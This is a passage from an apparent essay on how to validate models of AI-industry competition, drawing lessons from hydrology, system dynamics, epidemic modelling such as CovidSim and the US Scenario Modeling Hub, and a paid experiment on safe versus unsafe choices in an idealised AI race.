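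Rykiel seems right about the meaning of "validation". Engineers rely on models that are false in detail but work well enough, and it would be odd to have no word for checking that they do. Setting a purpose also answers the first step of the argument, since a modeller who claims only to be accurate to within 10 per cent doesn't need a closed system.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply by asking who decides what is adequate. A modeller who can't predict a quantity accurately enough may relax the criterion until the model passes. And a model that is adequate for showing compliance with a regulation is only as useful as the regulation. Sargent's rule of fixing the required accuracy before building the model guards against relaxing the criterion later, but not against choosing a lax one at the start.

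The context is the more serious difficulty. Someone could have used the data up to 1964 to declare the Arizona model valid for pumping at the assumed rate. Actual pumping differed from that rate, so the model failed outside its stated context and, by Rykiel's definition, was never invalidated. This would have been little help to a water authority that had to plan for whatever pumping took place. Purpose-relative validation works best where people use a model repeatedly under similar conditions and can see when conditions change. It gives much less support to a single forecast about a new situation, which is what a regulator of AI usually wants.

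The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed harder tests for this reason, as Andréassian describes. A modeller calibrates a model on dry years and tests it on wet ones, or calibrates it on one river basin and tests it on a neighbouring one. The strictest test changes both the climate and the basin. For AI, a modeller could calibrate on the period before the export controls of October 2022 and test on the period after it, or fit the model to another industry with a technology race and apply the same parameters to AI. A pass would show that the model still worked after at least one change of regime, but it would not validate any rules that the test didn't exercise.

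Andréassian also recommends judging separately how well a model explains and how well it predicts. Rykiel thinks a model built to develop theory needs no validation. This exemption could cover most race models, but only until someone uses them to recommend a policy, as Han and colleagues do.

### Right behaviour for the right reasons

System dynamics modellers had been debating the same question since the 1960s, and mostly settled on building confidence in a model through many tests. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, quotes the view that no model will ever be thoroughly validated, and adds that no responsible modeller would be satisfied with a single test. In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests, which *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* groups into tests of a model's structure, behaviour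 and policy implications.

The order of the tests matters. For Yaman Barlas, in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, validity means "Right behavior for the right reasons", so a match with past data is worth little if the causes in the model are wrong. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, sets out a sequence that starts with structure:

- **Structural tests** compare each equation with what people know about the system. They ask, for instance, whether the units balance and whether anything important is missing.
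- **Structure-oriented behaviour tests** run the model under unusual conditions that would expose a bad equation, such as setting an input to zero.
- **Behaviour pattern tests** compare the trends, cycles and turning points in the output with those in the data.

The small model of AI regulation in the section on feedback models shows why the middle group is useful. Capability C grows at a rate of a × G, and regulation L at a rate of k × G, where G = C − L is the gap between them. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.6, and capability starting above regulation, the curves look reasonable. But suppose a country regulates early, so that L starts at 2 and C at 1. The gap is then negative. Strict laws may stop AI from improving, but in this model they make capability fall toward −4, which is impossible.

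One repair is to let capability grow only when the gap is positive. This leaves every run that starts with a positive gap unchanged, so no comparison with past data from such a period could have revealed the error. Because the equations are a reconstruction, the AI Safety Camp team's own model may not have this fault. The team's choice to measure everything from 0 to 1 also weakens one of the structural tests. If grievance and regulation have no units, checking that the units balance will rarely catch a mistake.

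### What the *Limits to Growth* comparisons established

World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, is the best-known system dynamics model that later data seemed to vindicate. It projected population, industrial output, food, resources and pollution up to 2100. Many of the book's scenarios ended in collapse during the twenty-first century.

In 2008 Graham Turner compared three scenarios from The Limits to Growth with 30 years of data. The closest was the "standard run", in which society carries on as before and collapses as resources run short. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with four scenarios and newer data, and the standard run was no longer among the two closest. Of those two, one assumes twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. Herrington noted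 that the differences between scenarios were often still small, and that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020.

Data from the early decades can do little to show which scenario the world is following. If the world uses 1 unit of a resource in the first year and its use grows by 3 per cent a year, a stock of 100 units lasts 46 years and a stock of 200 lasts 65. If use stays on trend until the stock runs out, even perfect data on consumption in the first 46 years couldn't show which stock the world had. Depletion has a more gradual effect in World3, because resources cost more to extract as they run down, but its scenarios also share a long period of growth.

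The comparisons still count against the claim that the model was wildly wrong about growth, and the scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst in the 2021 comparison. They don't test the mechanism of collapse, because no collapse had occurred by then. Models of an AI race that end in catastrophe have the same problem, since models with and without a catastrophe can both match years of rising compute spending.

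### Several patterns at once

Ecologists who build agent-based models have a more demanding way to use limited data, called pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. It requires a model to reproduce several observed patterns at once, at different levels of the system. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* gives the example of small mammals whose numbers rise and fall in cycles. Many mechanisms can produce a cycle, but fewer can also reproduce how it changes with latitude, weather and the type of predator.

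Each pattern can be a weak test on its own. If one wrong model in five reproduces any given pattern by luck, and the patterns are independent, only one in 125 reproduces all three. Patterns with a common cause rule out fewer wrong models, because a model that produces one of them is likely to produce the others.

Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) explain in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* that modellers choose what to include so that the patterns could emerge, test alternative rules for the agents' behaviour to see which ones produce the patterns, and then narrow down the parameter values. A pattern can be qualitative, such as "output rises as this variable falls", as long as there is a reproducible way to decide whether the model matches it. The method reduces equifinality but doesn't remove it.

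### Three patterns from AI development in 2026

Qualitative patterns suit AI competition, where precise numbers are scarce. Three events from 2026 could serve as a start.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. That month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

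As patterns that a model could match or miss, these become:

- a developer delays a release after a bad test, although its rivals carry on;
- a developer gives up a promise to pause alone;
- developers that are still racing ask for a limit on everyone.

The models from earlier sections do rather badly:

| Model | Delays after a bad test | Gives up a promise to pause alone | Asks for a common limit |
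|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' game | No, developers learn nothing after choosing | Yes, if they reply to each other round by round | No, though all would gain from one |
| Han and colleagues' short race | No, there are no tests | Yes, a Conditionally Safe developer stops taking precautions if its rival does | No, though all would gain in the dilemma zone |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | In part, firms can pause but not because of a test | Possibly, if development gets too far ahead of safety research | No, though firms may need to coordinate on pausing |
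| AI Safety Camp's feedback model | No, it has no separate developers | No | No, industry lobbying obstructs regulation |

In Armstrong and colleagues' game with μ and e at 1, each developer's expected payoff is 0.25 in equilibrium and would be 0.50 if both put everything into safety. The developers therefore have a strong reason to want a binding rule, but they have no way to ask for one in the game. A modeller could reasonably count this as half a match in the last column.

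An agent-based model can produce all three patterns with one rule, which is that each developer does whatever is best for itself. In an invented example:

- **Delay.** A test finds a 10 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the developer 100. Fixing the problem takes two months, at a cost of 2 a month in customers lost to rivals. The developer spends 4 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so it delays the release.
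- **Pausing alone.** A year's pause costs 24 in lost customers. Because rivals carry on, the pause lowers the risk of an industry-wide catastrophe only from 20 to 16 per cent. If a catastrophe would cost the developer 200, this is worth 8, so it gives up the promise.
- **Pausing together.** If everyone pauses for a year, no customers leave and the developer loses only 6 in postponed income. The risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent, which is worth 20, so the developer asks for a common pause.

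A self-interested developer could be behind all three events, even though they may look inconsistent. The example also shows that a model of this kind must include a private loss from releasing a bad product, customers who leave during a delay, and a shared risk that one developer can't reduce much by itself. The private loss is the developer's only reason to delay, and the shared risk is its only reason to want a common pause.

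The model's match to the three results is weak evidence that it is right, because its numbers were chosen to give those results and many other numbers would do so too. The results also fit a rival explanation, in which developers don't fear a catastrophe but expect regulation to burden smaller competitors more than themselves. Such developers would still delay a product that might fail, drop a costly promise, and ask for rules.

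How developers respond to a specific proposed law is a fourth pattern that could help separate the two explanations. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states. This counts somewhat against the shared-risk explanation for OpenAI, since audits would bind its rivals too. But a company could sincerely want an international limit and still think a state audit law is badly designed. The explanation based on burdening competitors also has a difficulty, because we would expect OpenAI to support audits if small companies found them harder to afford.

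Grimm and colleagues note that useful patterns are often general, seen in several places or at several times. A shelved model and an abandoned promise are single events, which is another reason for caution. Some of the calls for restraint also came from individuals, including an Anthropic researcher who was leaving the company. A simulation whose agents are whole companies can't represent employees who disagree with their employer, so the modeller has to decide whose statements count as the developer's.

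The patterns also can't independently test a model built by someone who had already read about them. This problem is harder to see with language-model agents, because the underlying model may have been trained on news reports of the patterns. A better test would be to write down now what each explanation implies, for example that developers will delay less often when a close rival is about to release, and then check it against new cases.

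### Descriptions that others can rebuild

Outsiders can't make much use of these tests unless they can tell what the model does. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is the usual standard for describing agent-based models. Its seven elements cover the purpose, the agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels. The 2020 update added patterns to the first element, so that modellers state there what would make the model realistic enough for its purpose. Grimm and colleagues discourage vague purposes such as "explore", since a reader can't judge whether a model has achieved them.

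They also found that modellers tend to describe the model they had in mind instead of the program they wrote. Someone rebuilding the model then has to guess what the program did, as with Han and colleagues' race model, where the text and the payoff table differ on the setback risk.

*VISA* (Zhou He, 2026) replaces most of the prose with eight linked tables. Four describe the agents, including what each can observe and how it decides, and four describe the model as a whole, including its schedule and how to validate it. A program then checks the tables against nineteen consistency rules, one of which is that every function appears in the schedule. He used the tables to rebuild two published models in another programming language. A third, an industrial model, passed all nineteen rules, but rebuilding it would have required a proprietary software library and data that were not available.

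In a race model, tables like these would make it harder to leave a setback risk unstated. They would not reveal a reversed inequality if every table repeated the mistake. A complete description of a fictional industry would also pass as easily as one of a real industry, so the protocol helps with replication and with verification in the narrow sense, but other tests are needed for accuracy.

### Policies that hold up across many models

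Exploratory modelling, which Steven Bankes of RAND set out in 1993, starts from the possibility that no test will identify the right model. Analysts run many plausible models and look for policies that do tolerably well in nearly all of them, rather than optimising a policy for the best model. They also look for the conditions under which each policy fails. Planners use the approach under "deep uncertainty", when experts can't agree on the model or on the probabilities to put into it.

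Advocates of the approach have proposed using it for AI governance. They would build an agent-based model of governments, companies, civil society groups and users, and let the people affected choose which outcomes to track. A search algorithm would then test combinations of policies in tens of thousands of scenarios. The proposal is a rough sketch, but Han and colleagues' short race is simple enough to show how the method would work.

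A safe industry earns each developer 50 per round, counting only the prize. An unsafe one earns 50 × s × (1 − p_r), where s is the speed gained by skipping precautions and p_r is the risk of a setback. Suppose nobody knows p_r, and a regulator must choose between enforcing precautions and leaving developers alone. One cautious approach is to compare the most that each policy could lose relative to the other:

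| Highest value of s considered plausible | Worst loss from enforcing precautions | Worst loss from leaving developers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25 | 33 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 33 |

Enforcement does the most harm when setbacks never happen, because developers then give up speed without any benefit. Leaving developers alone does the most harm when p_r is just below 1 − 1/(3s), the point at which precautions would start to spread without help. Just below that point, unsafe developers earn only about 17, whatever the value of s.

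The cautious choice is to enforce precautions if the highest possible value of s is below about 1.67, and to leave developers alone if it is higher. But even if s might be as high as 2, enforcement is safer when a setback harms other people more than a fifth as much as it harms the developer, because the worst loss under enforcement is then smaller.

The regulator can therefore make progress without knowing p_r, but has to defend a range for s and a minimum for outside harm. Both are probably easier to argue about than the chance of a setback that almost nobody has observed. The result still depends heavily on the ranges chosen, and an analyst who wanted a particular answer could get it by changing one limit.

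All of these runs also share the winner-takes-all assumption, so a serious application to AI would need models with different structures, including some in which customers pay for safety and second place is profitable. Even then, the results would not cover structures that nobody had thought to include.

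## What epidemic models show about projections that people react to

People may change their behaviour when they hear an epidemic projection, a problem that is less common in hydrology. If the projected deaths don't occur, the model may have been wrong, or people may have acted on the projection. Models of AI competition have the same problem, because companies and regulators can read them.

### A projection and a forecast

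*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, used simulations to estimate that about 510,000 people would die of COVID-19 in Great Britain in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 475,000 deaths, because 81 per cent of a population of 65 million caught the virus in the simulation and Ferguson's team assumed that 0.9 per cent of infections were fatal.

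The 510,000 figure is a projection of what would happen under certain conditions, not a forecast of what will happen. Ferguson came close to making a forecast on 25 March, two days after the British lockdown began, when he told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The official count passed 20,000 a month later, so the forecast was wrong. Nobody can check the 510,000 figure in the same way, because its conditions never held.

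Modellers usually say whether their results are a forecast, though readers may not notice. On its page for an earlier Imperial paper, *Potential effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on a COVID-19 epidemic, 25 February 2020* (2020), the British government warns that the results "should not be interpreted as a forecast".

Many people had changed their behaviour before the lockdown, so the difference between the projected 510,000 deaths and the actual number can't be credited to the lockdown alone. In a survey of 2,108 British adults on 17 and 18 March, reported in *Report 10* (2020), 71 per cent said they had changed their behaviour in response to government guidance. The changes were self-reported, and the survey doesn't show how much any projection influenced them. Modellers advising the government later wrote in the JUNIPER Consortium's *Control Options for Mitigating a Rapid Rise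 in Infection* that people would probably take more care if cases rose sharply, but that the size of the response was hard to predict.

### When the announcement changes the outcome

Suppose a disease spreads in a city of a million people, each infected person at first infects R = 2.4 others, and 1 per cent of infections are fatal. In the simplest textbook model, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). In this city, 88 per cent catch it and about 8,800 die.

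Now suppose that people cut their contacts by 5 per cent for every 1,000 deaths in the published figure, and keep this up for the whole epidemic:

| Deaths announced | Cut in contacts | R after the cut | Deaths that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,800 | 44% | 1.34 | 4,600 |
| 6,500 | 32.5% | 1.62 | 6,500 |
| 4,600 | 23% | 1.85 | 7,500 |

The projection of 8,800 deaths is exactly right for the case where nobody reacts, but someone who compared it with the 4,600 deaths that followed would conclude that the model was wrong by a factor of nearly two. If the modeller then lowered the projection to 4,600, people would react less and 7,500 would die.

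Only an announcement of 6,500 comes true. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a self-consistent prediction of this kind exists if the outcome varies continuously with the announcement and stays within fixed limits. To find it, the modeller has to know how strongly people will react. The self-consistent prediction may also not be the best one to publish. In this example, it leads to 1,900 more deaths than the projection that doesn't come true.

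Agent-based models can include how people react to a projection. Chopra presents this as an answer to the Lucas critique, the economists' objection that past data can't show the effect of a policy if people adapt to it. But the modeller still needs the right rule for how people adapt. Chopra describes how fatigue and money worries changed people's compliance in New York during the pandemic, so that outcomes differed from what models predicted.

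### The dispute over CovidSim

The Imperial team's program, later called CovidSim, is an agent-based model adapted from one for influenza. Simulated people live in areas with realistic population densities and meet others at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The team compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which brings the average number of people each case infects below one.

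In the simulation, the best mitigation policy halved deaths to about 250,000, but patients would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. Suppression with all four main measures (isolating cases, quarantining their households, social distancing and closing schools) led to between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths over two years, depending on how infectious the virus was and how early the restrictions started. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, and their report helped turn British policy towards it.

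The code wasn't public at first, and after its release critics called it "totally unreliable" and a "buggy mess". Parts of it were about fifteen years old, and the original version could give different results when run twice with the same settings. Random variation is normal in such models, and modellers handle it by averaging many runs. But a programmer who can't repeat a run exactly can't easily tell an error from chance. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge thought much of the criticism of the team's software practices was perhaps justified, but that the code was not fundamentally flawed. John Carmack, a well-known game developer who spent several weeks cleaning up the code, reported that the bugs were generally in parts the simulations didn't use.

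On 29 May 2020, CODECHECK (2020), a service that reruns the programs behind scientific papers, issued a certificate for the report. Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge had run a reworked version of the code and got the same output as Ferguson did from that version. His numbers differed from those in the March report, mostly by less than 5 per cent. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons: the code's output no longer varied between identical runs, the population files were slightly different, and Eglen averaged ten runs where the March report had used one.

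The certificate shows that the published numbers came from the program, but not that the program was correct, because rerunning code that contains an error reproduces the error. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* describes the check as confirming the "quality" of the code, which rerunning it can't establish.

A group in Edinburgh came closer to testing the model itself. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, they reproduced the March predictions, then found that the model would have forecast the later data well if the Imperial team had assumed a more infectious virus. This is a sensible way to score a conditional projection, because it replaces an assumption that proved wrong and keeps the rest of the model. But it calibrates the model with hindsight, and many models could match one epidemic curve if someone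 chose their growth rate afterwards.

### Nineteen parameters out of 940

In February 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a sensitivity analysis of CovidSim. They counted 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of the others and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They gave each of the 19 a range based on data or expert opinion, treated every value in the range as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

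They measured influence by how much of the variance in predicted deaths came from each parameter on its own. Three parameters accounted for about half of it in one scenario and two thirds in the other:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious,
- how far social distancing reduced contacts,
- the delay before people with symptoms isolated.

Two of the three concern how people respond to the epidemic, which is also what the team had least chance of measuring in advance.

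Edeling and colleagues measured how much the model amplified uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of each input, and of predicted deaths, by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.20 for the inputs. For predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, so the model amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second. Some amplification is inevitable when a quantity grows exponentially. For example, if each case infects 1.1 people instead of 1.0, there are 2.6 times as many new cases after ten rounds of infection.

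The March report had given 8,700 deaths for the first scenario, and the updated program gave 9,500. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double the updated figure, and a few runs reached five or six times that figure. Even so, neither scenario's range of predictions included the number of deaths that Britain recorded. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, and the assumptions about when restrictions would begin and end made a large difference. Varying the parameters therefore didn't cover all of the uncertainty.

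These results weaken some of the report's claims more than others. A reader who took 8,700 as the likely death toll under suppression would have been badly misled. The case against mitigation had more room for error, because even a third of the simulated need for intensive care would have been more than twice what hospitals could provide. Edeling and colleagues analysed only suppression scenarios, so their threefold figure doesn't apply directly to mitigation or to the projection of 510,000 deaths.

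### Scoring fourteen rounds of scenarios

CovidSim was one model with one set of conditions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, asked several teams to project the same scenarios. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it released 14 rounds of projections, each from four to nine teams. A typical round had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of one uncertainty (such as vaccine uptake) with two levels of another (such as how easily a new variant spread).

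In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) asked whether the scenarios resembled what happened and, separately, how well the models performed when the scenarios were close to reality. A simple comparison of the projections with the data would mix up these two questions.

On the first question, they checked whether the true value of each uncertainty fell between the two levels that the scenarios had assumed. They found suitable data for 19 of the uncertainties, and the true value fell between the two levels for 14 of them. But in half of the rounds, a variant that nobody had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

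To answer the second question, they discarded all weeks after such a variant had passed 50 per cent of national cases. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenario closest to the recorded vaccination rates and the known properties of the variants. In seven rounds they kept two scenarios because they lacked the data to choose between them. They found no good data on how well people complied with measures such as distancing, so the assumptions they couldn't check included those most sensitive to people's reactions.

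The projections were scored partly by coverage. If a model's 95 per cent intervals are well calibrated, about 95 per cent of outcomes should fall inside them. A modeller could achieve this with uselessly wide intervals, so the projections were also given a score that penalises width. For a 95 per cent interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the outcome's distance outside it. If 130 people die, an interval of 80 to 120 scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, while an interval of 50 to 150 scores 100. If 100 people die, the narrow interval scores 40 and the wide one still scores 100. The full score combines the penalties for eleven intervals with the error of the median.

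The Hub combined the teams' projections into an ensemble by averaging probabilities. If one model gives an interval of 90 to 110 deaths and another gives 190 to 210, averaging the end points would produce 140 to 160, which lies outside both intervals. Averaging the probabilities instead produces an interval from about 90 to about 210, which covers both projections. The Hub also left out the highest and lowest probabilities at each point, which narrowed the intervals somewhat.

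| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's penalty divided by the naive baseline's | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's penalty divided by that of four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Individual models were far too confident, and combining them into an ensemble corrected most of this. The ensemble had the best score in 19 of 42 comparisons and was among the top three in 39. Overall, it beat a naive baseline that assumed current levels would continue, but in at least one round its penalty for case projections was more than three times the baseline's. It did worse than another group's forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which is unsurprising because those forecasters usually had newer data.

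The ensemble was poor at anticipating turning points. It correctly classified the trend as rising, flat or falling 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, but it identified only 24 per cent of the rises. Before the Delta wave of 2021, the projections gave a useful warning of a resurgence but missed its size and timing, even though the scenarios had assumed a range of transmissibility that included the variant's. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people taking fewer precautions when cases were low.

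The projections that should have scored best, those for the scenarios closest to reality, did so in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the others, the ensemble sometimes did well under assumptions further from the truth. Choosing scenarios after the event may also have made the Hub look better than the four-week forecasters, who had no alternatives to choose from. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the conditions that actually occurred, as the Edinburgh group did with CovidSim.

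None of these scores measures the effect of a policy. The Hub's projections informed the 2022 US decision to recommend new boosters for a wide age range. For that decision, the important number was the difference between the scenarios with and without the boosters, which could not be observed because only one of them could happen.

### Developers who read the model

Epidemic modellers had weekly counts from every state, several waves, and much established biology. Modellers of AI competition have nothing comparable, and they model so few people that one person who reads a projection could change the outcome.

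Reactions to a race model may also push the outcome towards the projection. People who hear that an epidemic will be terrible tend to make it less so, whereas a developer that hears its rivals will cut safety has a reason to cut its own. In the two-developer game from the first section, with μ and e both at 1, each developer puts half its budget into safety in equilibrium. If a modeller mistakenly publishes a figure of 30 per cent and each developer believes it about the other, each one's best reply is 43 per cent. This is closer to 30 per cent than the equilibrium was, so the projection looks more accurate than it was. If the modeller had wrongly announced that both would put everything into safety, each would have chosen 82 per cent. Scoring a published projection therefore requires finding out who read it and whether they acted on it.

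### What modellers of AI competition can copy

Modelers can publish their code without having any data on AI companies. Others can then look for errors and rerun an old model under the conditions that actually occurred. CovidSim's history suggests publishing the code before the results influence policy, because outsiders could not inspect the program until after the lockdown had begun.

Sensitivity analysis doesn't need outcome data either. In Han and colleagues' short race, the earnings of developers that all skip precautions vary with their speed and the risk of a setback. If speed could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2 and the risk anywhere from 0 to 1, the risk alone accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in earnings and speed for 6 per cent. The split depends on the ranges, but it suggests that measuring setbacks should come first.

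Modellers can also register scenarios in advance. A scenario might specify that no two of the five largest developers merge and that American export controls stay as they are until the end of 2027. If the modellers also register which events would invalidate the scenario, they can't later blame a failed projection on whatever happened to change. The Hub took about five weeks on average to go from defining its scenarios to publishing results, and even that delay shortened the time the scenarios were useful after publication. AI scenarios may not stay useful any longer than the Hub's did.

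A naive baseline is easy to build, and if a race model can't beat one, there is no evidence that its account of rivalry improves its predictions. For computing power, the obvious baseline assumes that last year's growth continues. The section on calibration gives two estimates of OpenAI's growth in 2025, which put the company at either 5.6 or 7.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, so a model could beat one version of the baseline and lose to the other.

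Ensembles need more preparation, because the models have to predict the same thing. Modellers can't average the long-run frequencies from Han and colleagues' model with the dates and probabilities of catastrophe from Gan's. If they agreed on common targets, they could reuse the Hub's methods and similar software. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared tools for combining and evaluating many teams' results.

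AI development supplies too few outcomes to check whether a model's intervals are calibrated. Suppose its 95 per cent intervals really contain only 79 per cent of outcomes, as the Hub's did for cases. With one outcome for each of five developers, all five would still fall inside their intervals 31 per cent of the time, and the model would appear to have passed. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent would take 13 independent outcomes, and in practice more, because developers buy similar chips and respond to the same news. Turning points are even harder to test, because the computing power of the leading developers has only gone up, so a baseline that always predicted a rise would have been right every year.

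Estimating a policy's effect requires cases with and without it. American states imposed and lifted restrictions at different times, which allowed comparisons, although people's voluntary caution complicated them. The leading American AI developers are all subject to the same export controls at the same time, so none can serve as the case without the policy.

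## Whether the simulated decision-makers choose as people do

Every model of the race contains a rule for how simulated developers choose, such as imitating whoever earns more, calculating a best reply or answering a prompt. There are too few real developers to show which rule is closest to how they choose, but researchers can put people in the same race and observe their choices. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who was lead author on the original race model, did this with paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

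### A race played for money

Between June 2024 and July 2025, 471 people joined an experiment through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished it. Each played one race against an anonymous opponent, with both playing companies seeking "technological supremacy". In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe, then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately (2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one). From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

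Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk for someone who had always chosen Unsafe was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and someone who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, each player could expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
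|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher levels, both players do much better if both play Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even at the highest level it carries a risk of only about 10 per cent over nine rounds. Each player therefore has an incentive to play Unsafe occasionally.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at the higher level and 55.8 per cent at the lower. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the gamble each player picked from a set of six before the race did not predict their play. A reanalysis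 in *Humans Are More Diverse* found a correlation of −0.015.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the race models. In Han and colleagues' short race with the same speeds, corner-cutting spreads when the risk is below 78 per cent, and precautions spread when it is above. The two games differ in their details, but raising the risk from 60 to 90 per cent should have crossed a similar threshold, and the players' behaviour didn't change.

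The group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent was added after the first results had come in. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, which differs significantly from each of the other groups in a simple statistical comparison. That comparison treats the two players in a pair as independent, although each reacts to the other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 per cent of this group but 23 per cent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The differences between the groups are no longer significant in a regression that allows for pairing, nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, so the evidence that the players responded to the level of risk at all is fairly weak.

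### What the players did respond to

With both predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice, on 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The fullest version gives these results:

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
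| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.7 | 0.048 |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Own last move was Unsafe | −0.193 | 0.8 | not significant |

According to the first row, a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. The player behaves roughly like a Conditionally Safe developer in the original race model, but follows the rule far less strictly.

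The result in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, needs a qualification. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. The regression lets the effect of position vary with the last moves, and adding up the published terms gives:

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Effect of each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
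| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.2 |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. When the regression estimates one effect for all situations, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant. A real fear of falling behind could still be hidden in these figures, because players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe. The leaders therefore include many people who were reckless from the start, and the regression can't fully separate their habits from the effect of leading.

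The response to the rival's last move is also less certain than it appears in the first table. The registered analysis plan used a different regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make partners' choices similar even if neither was reacting to the other. This regression also finds a strong effect that the other does not: people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

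None of these factors predicts an individual choice well. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a machine-learning model given both players' last moves, the gap between them, the risk level and the round scored 54 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The experiment therefore supports reciprocity as a tendency across many players, but gives much less support to a simulation in which every developer follows a fixed rule.

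### An evolutionary model fitted to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han also tested whether imitation could produce the choices they had seen. Their model keeps the copying rule and the three strategies of the original race model (Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe). It adds a fourth, which also copies the rival's last move but starts with Unsafe. As before, β is the strength of imitation, while μ is now the probability that a player adopts a strategy at random. They took β = 2 and μ = 0.02 as their reference setting. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the predictions at that setting, which compare with people's choices as follows:

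| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The model is wrong by 44 percentage points on average, whereas a guess of 50 per cent for every group would have been wrong by 9. The model also predicts a sharp fall in Unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent, where people's play did not change, and almost no difference between 10 and 60 per cent, where it perhaps did.

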